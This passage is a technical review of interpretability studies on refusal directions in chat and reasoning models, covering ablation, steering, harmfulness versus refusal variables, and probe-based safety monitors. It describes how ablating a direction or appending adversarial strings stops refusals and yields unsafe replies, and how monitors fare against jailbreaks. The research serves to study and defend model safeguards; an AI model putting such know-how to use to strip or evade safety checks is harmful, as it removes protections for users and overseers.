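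7. Compare the edited activations with natural ones, and repeat any null result with the later components held at their ordinary values.
8. Test the directions on new prompts of a different kind, including free-form replies, before naming the variable.

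## The refusal direction: what ablating it showed

Most research on refusal directions builds on the experiment by Arditi and colleagues. Because of its prompts, selection rule and measurements, the experiment could not settle what their direction represents. Later researchers have questioned whether a single direction can account for refusal at all, and some of their results are also evidence about what the original direction represents.

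### Choosing the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They then computed a candidate difference-in-means direction at every layer and every template token between the request and the reply.

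To choose among the candidates, they used 32 more prompts of each type and measured the log-odds that a reply would begin with a typical refusal phrase. They selected the direction whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero, making refusal more likely than not. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. Finally, it had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only control particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

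These rules favor directions that control refusal without disturbing the model's other behavior. None tests whether the model still represents harm, so a direction for perceived harm could be selected if ablating it stopped refusals most completely. The selected position was the decision token in nine of the 13 models, but in the two Llama-3 models it was the marker that closes the user's turn, one token after the position where Zhao and colleagues later located harmfulness. The selected layer ranged from 26 to 78 percent of the way through the network. "The refusal direction" may therefore represent different variables in different models.

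The prompts could not separate harmfulness from refusal either. In their validation and test sets, Arditi and colleagues made the two even more closely correlated by discarding harmful prompts that the model was likely to accept and harmless prompts that it was likely to refuse. A crossed design would have included those two combinations as well. The subject matter also differed, since the harmful instructions were about hacking and violence while the harmless ones were about grammar and speeches.

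### Refusals that stopped and refusals that appeared

After ablating the direction at every layer and token, Arditi and colleagues tested each model on 100 new harmful instructions. They counted replies that contained a stock refusal phrase, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was unsafe. The models refused less often and gave more unsafe replies. Adding the direction at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions, which the models had almost always accepted before.

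The two measures sometimes disagreed, in ways that affect how to interpret the direction. With its direction removed, the largest Qwen model opened one reply with a stock refusal and then helped anyway, so a model can still produce the wording of a refusal without refusing. Gemma 7B, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, wrote what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb. That reply doesn't show whether the model still represented the request as dangerous, because it might have settled on an innocent reading either way.

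Requests that stay harmful while the model stops refusing are more informative. Arditi and colleagues used a nonsense string that made the smallest Qwen model comply with harmful requests when added after them. They measured the value along the refusal direction at the last token for 128 such requests. It fell to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. If the direction represented how harmful a request was, we would expect the value to stay high. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found a representation of harmfulness that such strings barely changed.

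This is only weak evidence that the direction encodes refusal rather than perceived harm. In the same experiment, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the nonsense string. Information about the harm may therefore never have reached the last token, and activation along a direction for perceived harm would then have fallen too. The test also covered only one string and one small model.

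### Why a steered model called yoga dangerous

Gemma 7B normally complies when asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. With the refusal direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and can strain the body. The obvious explanation is that steering made the model represent the request as harmful, which led to the refusal.

The reply is also consistent with a direction that encodes only refusal. It begins with "I am unable to provide information" and gives the reason afterwards. A language model generates text in order, and refusals in its training data usually cite harm, so a model that had begun to refuse for no reason might add the usual one. One could test this by starting an unsteered model's reply with the same words and checking whether the continuation describes yoga as dangerous. The answer to a separate question about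 harm, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, is better evidence than the justification inside a refusal.

### Cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues' procedure yields a single direction for each model because it returns only the best candidate. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They used gradient descent to find directions that stopped refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and left replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone consists of all the directions

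r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from these cones generally controlled refusal, although the weakest directions in each cone did worse as the number of dimensions grew.

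A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal variables. Suppose that the whole refusal signal lies along one unit vector b, and that c is a perpendicular vector that carries nothing. Then

v₁ = (b + c)/√2 and v₂ = (b − c)/√2

are at right angles, and ablating either one removes half of the signal. Every direction between them removes at least half. If the model needs more than half of the signal to refuse, the whole two-dimensional cone controls refusal, even though there is only one variable. In an n-dimensional cone of this kind, each edge can remove as little as 1/n of the signal, so the weakest directions should do worse as n grows, as they did in the experiment.

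Ablating a direction in one layer doesn't change the component along any perpendicular direction in that layer, but later layers can mix the two. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer l in that set,

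cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x̃⁽ˡ⁾, λ)

where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the ordinary activation and x̃⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation when μ has been ablated in all layers up to that point. The same must hold with λ and μ exchanged. In other words, ablating one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

Ablating a gating variable would weaken the later signal for the behavior it gates, but ablating the behavior's signal would not weaken the gating variable. In the experiment, ablating either of the two perpendicular directions affected the other, so neither looks like a purely upstream cause of the other.

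Wollschläger and colleagues penalized such influence during their search and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Ablating each one still reduced refusals more than ablating a random direction did, though the directions found later had less effect. In a small Gemma model, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from several layers added nothing. The researchers could also lower the model's activation along the first independent direction by changing only the text of the prompt, which makes it less likely that the search had found a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

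The independent directions are better evidence than the cones that refusal depends on more than one signal, but they do not identify the signals. The search optimized every direction on the same target replies, which came from models that Wollschläger and colleagues had edited along the difference-in-means direction. None of the training goals concerned the model's judgment of harm. One of the independent directions could represent a type of harm, another the topic of the request, and another a habit of wording.

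### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, which offers another way to separate refusal from perceived harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six involved safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Four involved requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. The eleventh was mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

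Each direction was the average activation on 32 prompts that call for one kind of refusal minus the average on 32 benign prompts. On Gemma, the cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, at 0.92, while a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling error does not explain these differences, because directions from different samples of the same kind had similarities of 0.96 or more.

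Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues built a test set in which the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the benign ones, depending on the direction. Rates this close to 100 percent could hide differences between the directions. At a weaker setting, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 47 percent for the incomplete-request direction to 100 percent for several safety directions.

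The trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was still similar across directions. For example, steering along the crime direction at a strength of 30 produced about the same two refusal rates as steering along the treated-as-a-person direction at 60. The one clear exception was the incomplete-request direction on Qwen, which left refusals at about 50 percent, where they had started.

Ablation distinguished the kinds of prompt much better. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction and tested each model on 47 prompts of each kind.

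| Kind of request | Gemma still refused | Llama still refused | Qwen still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
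| General safety (WildGuardMix dataset) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot dataset) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 4% | 30% | 6% |

The Gemma column is the most reliable because Gemma had refused all the prompts before the ablation. The other two models have no such baseline. On Gemma, ablating the safety direction stopped more than half of the refusals in all four non-safety categories. Perceived harm should play little part when a model says a question is incomplete, so the direction must also have carried something that these refusals share with safety refusals. The refusals that remained must have depended on something else.

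It is uncertain how much the different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. On a separate pool that mixed all of them, ablating a direction computed from safety prompts stopped 96 percent of the policy-related refusals on Gemma but only 25 percent of the others. On Qwen the figures were 92 and 76 percent. The results also depended on which prompts were used to compute the direction. Ablating that direction, which came from a curated sample of WildGuardMix, stopped 76 percent of all refusals in the Gemma pool, but ablating one from another sample of the same dataset stopped 2 percent. When an ablation fails, the cause may therefore be a poor estimate of the direction rather than a separate mechanism.

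Joad and colleagues also compared prompts from all four cells of a crossed design on Gemma, at one layer near the middle of the network and at one template token just before the reply. The expected figures below assume that the prompts differ only in one harm variable and one refusal variable, and that these variables are equally strong and at right angles to each other.

| Contrasts compared | Expected cosine | Measured cosine |
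|---|---|---|
| (Refused harmful − accepted benign) and (refused benign − accepted benign) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| (Refused harmful − accepted benign) and (refused harmful − accepted harmful) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| (Refused harmful − accepted harmful) and (refused benign − accepted benign) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The standard contrast, refused harmful prompts minus accepted benign ones, had almost no similarity to the contrast between refused and accepted benign prompts. Noise explains only a little of this, since repeated estimates of the benign contrast had a similarity of 0.77 to each other. The explanation also can't be that the model refused benign prompts that looked harmful to it, since the similarity between the two contrasts would then have been above 0.71. Joad and colleagues conclude that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a general refusal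 axis.

The low similarity is hard to reconcile with the ablation results, in which the safety direction also affected refusals unrelated to harm. A small overlap may be enough to change whether the model refuses, and *How Far Can You Steer?* likewise found that cosine similarity barely predicts the size of side effects. The results fit a mixture better than either explanation alone, with the direction mostly reflecting what distinguishes harmful prompts, including their topics, but also containing a smaller component that many refusals use.

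### The reasons that models give

The choice of steering direction also affects the reason a model gives for refusing. For each direction, Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and had another language model classify the reasons. On Gemma, every reply with the treated-as-a-person direction cited the limits of an AI. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, for example, the steered model replied that it was not capable of stealing. With the incomplete-request direction, Gemma treated 76 percent of prompts as unclear, and with the safety directions it mostly cited harm and ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama, where safety was still the most common reason with several non-safety directions.

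Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this with a finer measure and matched random controls. They asked Gemma-2-9B questions about itself, such as what its system prompt was. The model normally declines these by describing itself as a language model. When they added the difference in activations between harmful and neutral prompts at one layer, the model still declined in over 80 percent of cases, but words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. In one reply, the steered model described a question about its guidelines as a request for information that could harm others.

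This resembles the yoga example, except that here the model was already refusing. The direction must therefore carry more than the choice to refuse. It could carry perceived harm, which the model then reports, or only the vocabulary of safety refusals. The word count cannot distinguish these possibilities, particularly since the list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". The experiment also used only ten questions, though the rate was above the unsteered average for all of them.

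Khindkar and Povarova also found a hint that recognizing harm and refusing are separable in late layers. They removed 250 features associated with harmful prompts, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many parts of which only a few are active at once. At layer 31 of 42, this changed the replies to only a few of the 20 prompts, from the usual "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". We would expect this if late layers mainly handle how the model refuses, after earlier ones have registered the harm.

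### Models that reason before replying

A chat model that doesn't reason in writing before it replies has to begin its refusal with the first words of its reply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so they can decide whether to refuse at many points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final replies per chain.

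Replies varied much less when the chain of thought stayed the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the chain left an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. Some prompts produced full refusals after one chain and full compliance after another. In a model trained on a larger model's outputs, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the same request. The written reasoning therefore mediates refusal, in addition to any direction in the activations.

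Yamaguchi and colleagues then estimated refusal directions by contrasting prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently accepted, using either the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. This contrast targets refusal more directly than one between harmful and harmless prompts, but the refused prompts are still likely to be more harmful on average. Ablation increased compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms.

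The result may be weaker because the chain of thought restates the harm of a request in words, which the model can still use after the ablation. A direction averaged over hundreds of reasoning tokens may also include parts of ordinary reasoning, which would explain some of the lost ability. Either way, the finding that ablation stops refusal with little loss of ability does not fully hold for reasoning models.

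### Side effects as evidence about specificity

If a direction encoded only the refusal of harmful requests, ablating it should change little else. In the models Arditi and colleagues tested, general knowledge and mathematics scores stayed close to normal, but scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, consistently dropped. The largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this happens because the questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are similar to topics models refuse to discuss.

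Some of this loss is avoidable. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Ablating directions they found by gradient descent stopped refusals about as well but lowered scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. The difference-in-means direction must therefore contain something that matters for truthful answers but is not needed for refusal.

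Ablation can also change what models report about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Before ablation, it reported one in 10.8 percent of these trials and never when nothing had been injected. After they ablated the refusal direction, it reported one in 63.8 percent of trials with an injection and 7.3 percent of trials without. It also named the right concept in 24.1 percent of injection trials, up from 4.6 percent. Four other models gave similar results.

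The question about injected thoughts contains nothing harmful, so a direction for perceived harm is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers had predicted the effect, reasoning that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. That fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the safety direction contributes to refusals when a user treats the model as a person. Other evidence in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that ablation removed a habit of denial rather than creating a new ability. The direction that separated detected from undetected concepts had a cosine similarity of only −0.09 with the refusal direction, and the components that detect injections worked with or without the ablation. But the ablated model became incoherent at higher injection strengths, so the researchers had to halve the strength of the injected vectors.

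Reports about the model's own earlier replies changed in the opposite direction. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten models harmful requests and, in one condition, supplied the first words of the reply themselves, so that the model carried on from text it had not written. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Their recognition gap is

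Δ = P(claims the reply | natural reply) − P(claims the reply | inserted opening)

A large gap means the model disowns replies with an inserted opening more often than its own replies. The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. On average, though, the ten models still claimed 25.3 percent of replies with inserted openings as intended. When they disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or refusal rules.

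Ablating the refusal direction reduced the gap to nearly zero in the six models where Nguyen and colleagues tested it. Ablating random directions also reduced the gap in most cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the refusal direction is not the only mediator. An ablated model also tends to comply with harmful requests even when nobody has inserted any text, so its natural replies come to resemble the ones with inserted openings. The gap could then shrink because the two sets of replies had become alike, even if the model's ability to recognize inserted text had not changed.

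## Harmfulness and refusal as two variables

If perceived harm gates refusal, a model should represent the two separately, and one should sometimes occur without the other. Arditi and colleagues used almost no prompts where this happens. Zhao and colleagues collected some, compared activations at two tokens, and steered along a direction from each token to see which direction changed the model's judgment of harm. They used chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

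They began by noticing that models refused harmful requests much less often when the chat template tokens after the request were removed, even though the requests themselves were unchanged. Refusal therefore seemed to form, at least sometimes, at those last few tokens, after the model had read everything the user wrote. But the models may have refused less because a chat model without its template behaves less like an assistant in general, so the observation was a reason to examine those tokens but didn't prove that refusal forms there.

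### Four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmful, refused harmless and accepted harmless. In the first and last groups the model behaves as its developers intended. They used the average activations of these two groups as reference points, and asked which one the remaining requests resembled. One of their measures was a difference of cosine similarities:

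S(x) = cos(x, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(x, μ(accepted harmless))

A positive S means the activation x is closer to the refused harmful group. The two reference groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so S has opposite signs for them whichever variable the activations at a token encode. Distinguishing the variables requires the two groups of errors, which are harmful prompts the model accepts and harmless prompts it refuses.

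| Group | Sign of S if the token carries harmfulness | Sign of S if the token carries refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | Positive | Positive |
| Accepted harmless | Negative | Negative |
| Accepted harmful | Positive | Negative |
| Refused harmless | Negative | Positive |

At the instruction token, the activations clustered by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the decision token, the activations clustered instead by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the request. When they averaged over the middle layers, the instruction token was the only position where both the accepted harmful requests and the refused harmless ones clustered by harmfulness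 in every model.

This comparison shows which variable is stronger at a token, but not that the other is absent. Suppose an activation is h·a + f·b, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for a refused request and 0 otherwise, and the vectors a and b are at right angles. An accepted harmful request is then a distance |b| from the refused harmful group and |a| from the accepted harmless group. It is closer to the refused harmful group whenever a is longer than b, even if b is nearly as long. The instruction token may therefore already contain much information about whether the model will refuse.

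Zhao and colleagues raise a further objection to their own reading of the decision token. A model might accept a harmful request because it misclassified the request as harmless, and refuse a harmless one because it misclassified it as harmful. Activations at the decision token would then cluster the same way whether they encoded the mistaken classification or refusal. Activations at the instruction token are evidence against this explanation, because there the same requests cluster by their actual harmfulness. But the model could classify a request correctly at the instruction token and revise that classification by the decision token, and clustering alone cannot rule that out.

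### Jailbreaks that lower one score and not the other

Zhao and colleagues treat a request's position between the clusters at the instruction token as the model's "belief" about harm, and its position at the decision token as its belief about refusal. The two scores did not always agree. Jailbreak prompts had a negative refusal score overall, but some kinds of jailbreak still had a high harm score.

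Arditi and colleagues' experiment with a nonsense string left open whether the model stopped detecting harm or still detected it, but this no longer led to refusal. A high harm score at an earlier token supports the second explanation, at least for jailbreaks that leave that score high.

If a model represents a request as harmful but this doesn't trigger a refusal, a developer could try to strengthen the link between the two. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions. However, it describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions before the reply begins, which implies that they weaken the model's representation of harm as well as its refusal.

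### Why causing refusals cannot separate the directions

The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, both at the instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the decision token, as in most of the models Arditi and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions on Llama 2, an angle of about 84 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar value, 0.16, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B.

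A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they encode different variables if the directions come from different tokens. A model could store a single variable along one direction at the instruction token and another at the decision token, which would also produce a low cosine. To establish that the variables differ, researchers have to show that the directions have different effects.

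Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse. If perceived harm causes refusal, raising perceived harm also raises the refusal signal, which makes the model refuse. Raising the refusal signal directly skips the first step but produces the same result. An experiment that records only the model's reply therefore can't distinguish the two directions.

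Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a task in which perceiving harm leads to one answer and a tendency to refuse leads to the opposite one. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because both hypotheses predict that the model will refuse all of them.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues built such a task by asking a question about each request. The prompt states what the user wants, for example to make a cake, and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" It tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the ordinary pattern, in which the model responds to harmful requests with negative words such as "Sorry" and to harmless ones with agreement. One sentence in their forum post swaps the expected answers, but the post's figure caption and their conference slides match the version here.

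The two directions now have different effects on a harmless request.

| Steering on a harmless request | Reply to the request itself | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Refuses | Generally still "No" |

The middle row is the most informative. The same direction makes the model refuse the request in one setting and say "Certainly" in the other, so it cannot only be promoting certain words. Raising perceived harm would produce both responses, because harm calls for a refusal in the first setting and an affirmative answer in the second.

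The last row is harder to interpret because "No" is also the answer without steering, so a vector that did nothing in this task would give the same result. An effect is easier to see with harmful requests. When asked about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", as expected if the model now represents the request as less harmful. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction also changes it to "No".

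The refusal direction is much more likely to be pushing the model toward negative words, whatever the question, than to be making it judge bombs harmless, since the same direction ordinarily makes the model refuse. That answer is strong evidence that the direction does not mainly carry perceived harm, which would have pushed the model toward "Certainly".

It also means that an unchanged "No" on a harmless request does not show that the model's judgment was unchanged. Suppose the model answers "Certainly" whenever

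t = 2h − 2r − 1

is above 0, where h is perceived harm and r is a push toward negative words. Without steering, t is −1 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one. Now take a supposed refusal direction that raises r by 1 but also raises h by 0.4. It brings t to −2.2 for the harmless request and −0.2 for the harmful one, so the model says "No" to both, as in the experiment. The direction nonetheless raised perceived harm by 40 percent of the gap between the two kinds of request. The task can therefore show that refusal words dominate the direction without showing that it is free of harm.

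Neutral labels would give a cleaner test. If the model had to answer "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, with the labels swapped on half the trials, a push toward negative words would favor neither answer. Any consistent change would then reflect the model's judgment of harmfulness. The test also needs matched random controls. Reblitz-Richardson later tried to repeat the task and got a result that held up in only one of two models.

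### Answering "No" and declining to answer

Another objection is that Zhao and colleagues use "refusal" for two different measurements. In their ordinary steering experiments, they counted replies that contained stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry". In the reply inversion task, the refusal rate they plot is the rate of answering "No". A model that says "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question correctly, not refused it. If adding the refusal direction produces an answer like this, one could doubt that the direction mediates refusal at all.

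When a reader raised this, the authors agreed that the plotted rate is the rate of "No". They said the name "refusal direction" mainly describes its function, since steering along it makes the model produce words that express refusal, and those words vary with the context. They hypothesized that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with such words. They also expected mixed results if the prompt did not ask for one of two fixed answers, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining to reply, and sometimes still saying something like "No".

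This reply keeps the second variable separate from harmfulness but changes what that variable is. A decision to decline would be specific to refusal, and the model's wording would follow from it. A preference for negative words is shallower and could in principle affect prompts unrelated to refusal, such as a question about whether Paris is in Germany. The task cannot distinguish the two, because the model can express either one only by saying "No".

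Ablating Arditi and colleagues' version of the direction also led to more unsafe replies, which suggests that the direction does more than promote stock phrases. Still, the first words of a reply influence the rest, so a push toward "Sorry" at the start could produce a full refusal without any separate decision to refuse. Adding a third permitted answer to the task, such as "I would rather not say", would let the model decline without denying the harm.

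### Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests

Fine-tuning offers another way to separate harm from refusal. Training a model to accept harmful requests produces many examples of harm without refusal, which are rare in ordinary chat models. Researchers can also give the model the same requests before and after training, so differences in wording cannot explain a change in behavior, as they might when comparing the four groups of prompts.

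Zhao and colleagues found that such fine-tuning reversed the model's refusals but had minimal impact on its internal representation of harmfulness. If the representation at the instruction token had depended on the upcoming refusal, it should have weakened too. This supports the claim that the token carries information about something other than refusal.

The fine-tuning test is weaker evidence that the variable is harmfulness. Fine-tuning doesn't change the request's text, so any stable property of the text, such as its topic, vocabulary or punctuation, would pass the same test. To identify the variable as harmfulness, researchers would need to change how harmful a request is while keeping these properties fixed.

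Zhao and colleagues also tentatively connect their findings to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly in one area starts doing so in others. They found that harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. Fine-tuning on examples from one category could therefore weaken refusal in every category by weakening a signal they share. They offer this as one possible cause and leave testing it to later work.

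### The harmfulness reading as a classifier

The harm reading can stay high when the model complies, so it could serve as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues' version, Latent Guard, checks whether a request's activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, and the system can cut off the reply if the harmful one is closer. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, on jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompting templates, and on the two groups of errors.

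Latent Guard performed comparably to Llama Guard 3 overall and better in some cases. The largest reported difference was on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75 percent correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8 percent correctly. These prompts had all jailbroken the model, so a classifier based on the refusal signal should have missed most of them. They were also all harmful, so a classifier could score well by flagging everything. But Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so a tendency to flag too much does not explain its results.

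Latent Guard is a probe, so its accuracy shows that information about harmfulness is available at the instruction token, but not that the model uses this information when deciding whether to refuse. The steering experiments test whether the model uses the direction as a whole, but they don't separately test whichever part of it makes Latent Guard accurate.

### The last token of the request

The harmfulness direction comes from a single token, and the text at that token can differ systematically between harmful and harmless prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They gave the same kind of safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 mixtures of training data. Following Zhao and colleagues, they computed each model's harmfulness direction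 at the last token of the instruction, from 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, intending to compare it with the refusal direction.

They then measured how far the identity of the last token explained a prompt's position along the harm direction:

η² = variance of the average projection across final tokens ÷ total variance of the projection

An η² of 1 would mean that the final token alone determines the reading. In 71 of the 75 runs, η² was between 0.97 and 0.99. In the other four, it was between 0.03 and 0.05, and what the direction measured in those runs is unknown.

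A likely cause was in the instructions used to compute the direction. Of the harmful ones, 84 percent ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. The difference in means is then a mixture, roughly

r = a + 0.65·c

where a carries harm and c carries the fact that the request ends in a word. The 0.65 is the gap between 84 and 19 percent. At the last token the residual stream starts out as an encoding of that very token, so c may be much longer than a, and the reading then mostly records how the request ends.

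The models' agreement with one another fits this explanation. In 21 of the 25 data mixtures, harm readings from models with different pretraining runs correlated at about 0.99 across prompts, as expected if the models were all responding to the same final tokens. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts that ended in the same token, the correlation in those mixtures fell to 0.74. Some shared signal remained, though this does not show that it was harmfulness. The final token of the request also affected the refusal direction, but less, explaining 19 to 57 percent of the variance in its projections at the last template token.

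This does not show that Zhao and colleagues measured punctuation instead of harmfulness. The two studies used different models, and the confound arises only if the harmful and harmless prompts end differently. The study behind this finding also made its main comparisons among jailbreak prompts that all contain a harmful request. Harmfulness varies less among such prompts than between a harmful and a harmless set, so the final token can account for a larger share of the variance.

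The confound nevertheless most weakens their evidence from clustering at the instruction token, because prompts that end alike would cluster there whether or not the model refused them. The pattern appeared only at that token and survived fine-tuning, which would also happen if it reflected only what the last token was. Latent Guard's results are less affected, since it worked on several kinds of jailbreak, but matched endings would make them more convincing.

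The reply inversion result is the least vulnerable to this contamination. Steering along a direction that only records whether a sentence ends in a full stop has no obvious way to make a model say that a cake could cause harm. Steering along the mixture a + 0.65·c could still do so, because it adds a as well as c. Contamination can therefore ruin a direction for measurement while leaving it able to change the model's judgment. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by ending every request with the same punctuation, or by subtracting the average for each final token before computing the direction.

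### Two variables that usually move together

Karne (2026) raises a different challenge to the separation in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. When harmful requests were less explicit, the harm and refusal readings fell together, and a classifier built on the harm reading showed the same drop. Two variables could still produce this result, because a gating variable and the behavior it gates should usually move together. But the result limits the claim that models keep recognizing harm when they fail to refuse, because some failures begin with a weaker harm reading.

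Joad and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the account. On Gemma, the standard contrast between refused harmful and accepted harmless requests had little in common with the contrast between refused and accepted harmless requests. The two should be similar if activations just before the reply mainly carry refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues tested what adding a direction causes, while Joad and colleagues examined what a difference between prompts contains, and a mixed direction could affect the reply mainly through its smaller component. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so neither result settles what the direction in the other study represents.

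The evidence best supports the limited claim that, in the models Zhao and colleagues tested, the refusal direction does not work the way perceived harm would, because it makes the models less likely to say that a request is harmful. The evidence is weaker that the refusal direction contains no harm information, and weaker still that there is a single, general harmfulness variable. The variation between categories of risk suggests that several kinds of perceived harm may contribute to a more general refusal signal. If so, a direction averaged over many harmful prompts would mix these kinds, and steering along it could make a request about a cake seem harmful without showing which kind of harm the model had represented.

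## What the refusal decision reads: a test with swapped activations

Chat models can distinguish right from wrong in stories unrelated to harmful requests. Their refusals could depend on all of this moral information or only on a narrower signal that a request is harmful. To test which, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of a model's activations between matched requests, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo-3. In the paper's terms, refusal "reads" a variable if changing that variable inside the model changes the refusal signal.

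### Matched requests and a moral subspace

The experiment used request twins, pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral standing. In one illustrative pair, the user wants help either embezzling from an employer or handling the employer's funds honestly. A full swap is an interchange intervention that puts one twin's activations into the run on the other. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far the activations at the decision token had moved along the refusal direction and along a second direction, which separated activations before an approving moral judgment from those before a disapproving one.

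The moral content came from three datasets: stories about everyday actions, fables, and short statements about conduct. Each dataset gave one difference-in-means direction between moral and neutral texts. The three directions together span a three-dimensional (rank-3) moral subspace. A partial swap exchanges only the part of the activations that lies inside a chosen subspace, and its transfer coefficient is

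R = change from swapping only the subspace ÷ change from swapping everything

An R of 1 means the subspace reproduces the whole effect of a full swap, and 0 means it reproduces none. In the first 23 pairs, a full swap moved the refusal reading by −0.0833 and a swap of the moral subspace moved it by −0.0282, so R was 0.34. The same two swaps moved the moral judgment reading by 0.0459 and 0.0237, so R was 0.52. Swapping a random three-dimensional subspace moved the refusal reading by only −0.0005.

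### Widening the subspace

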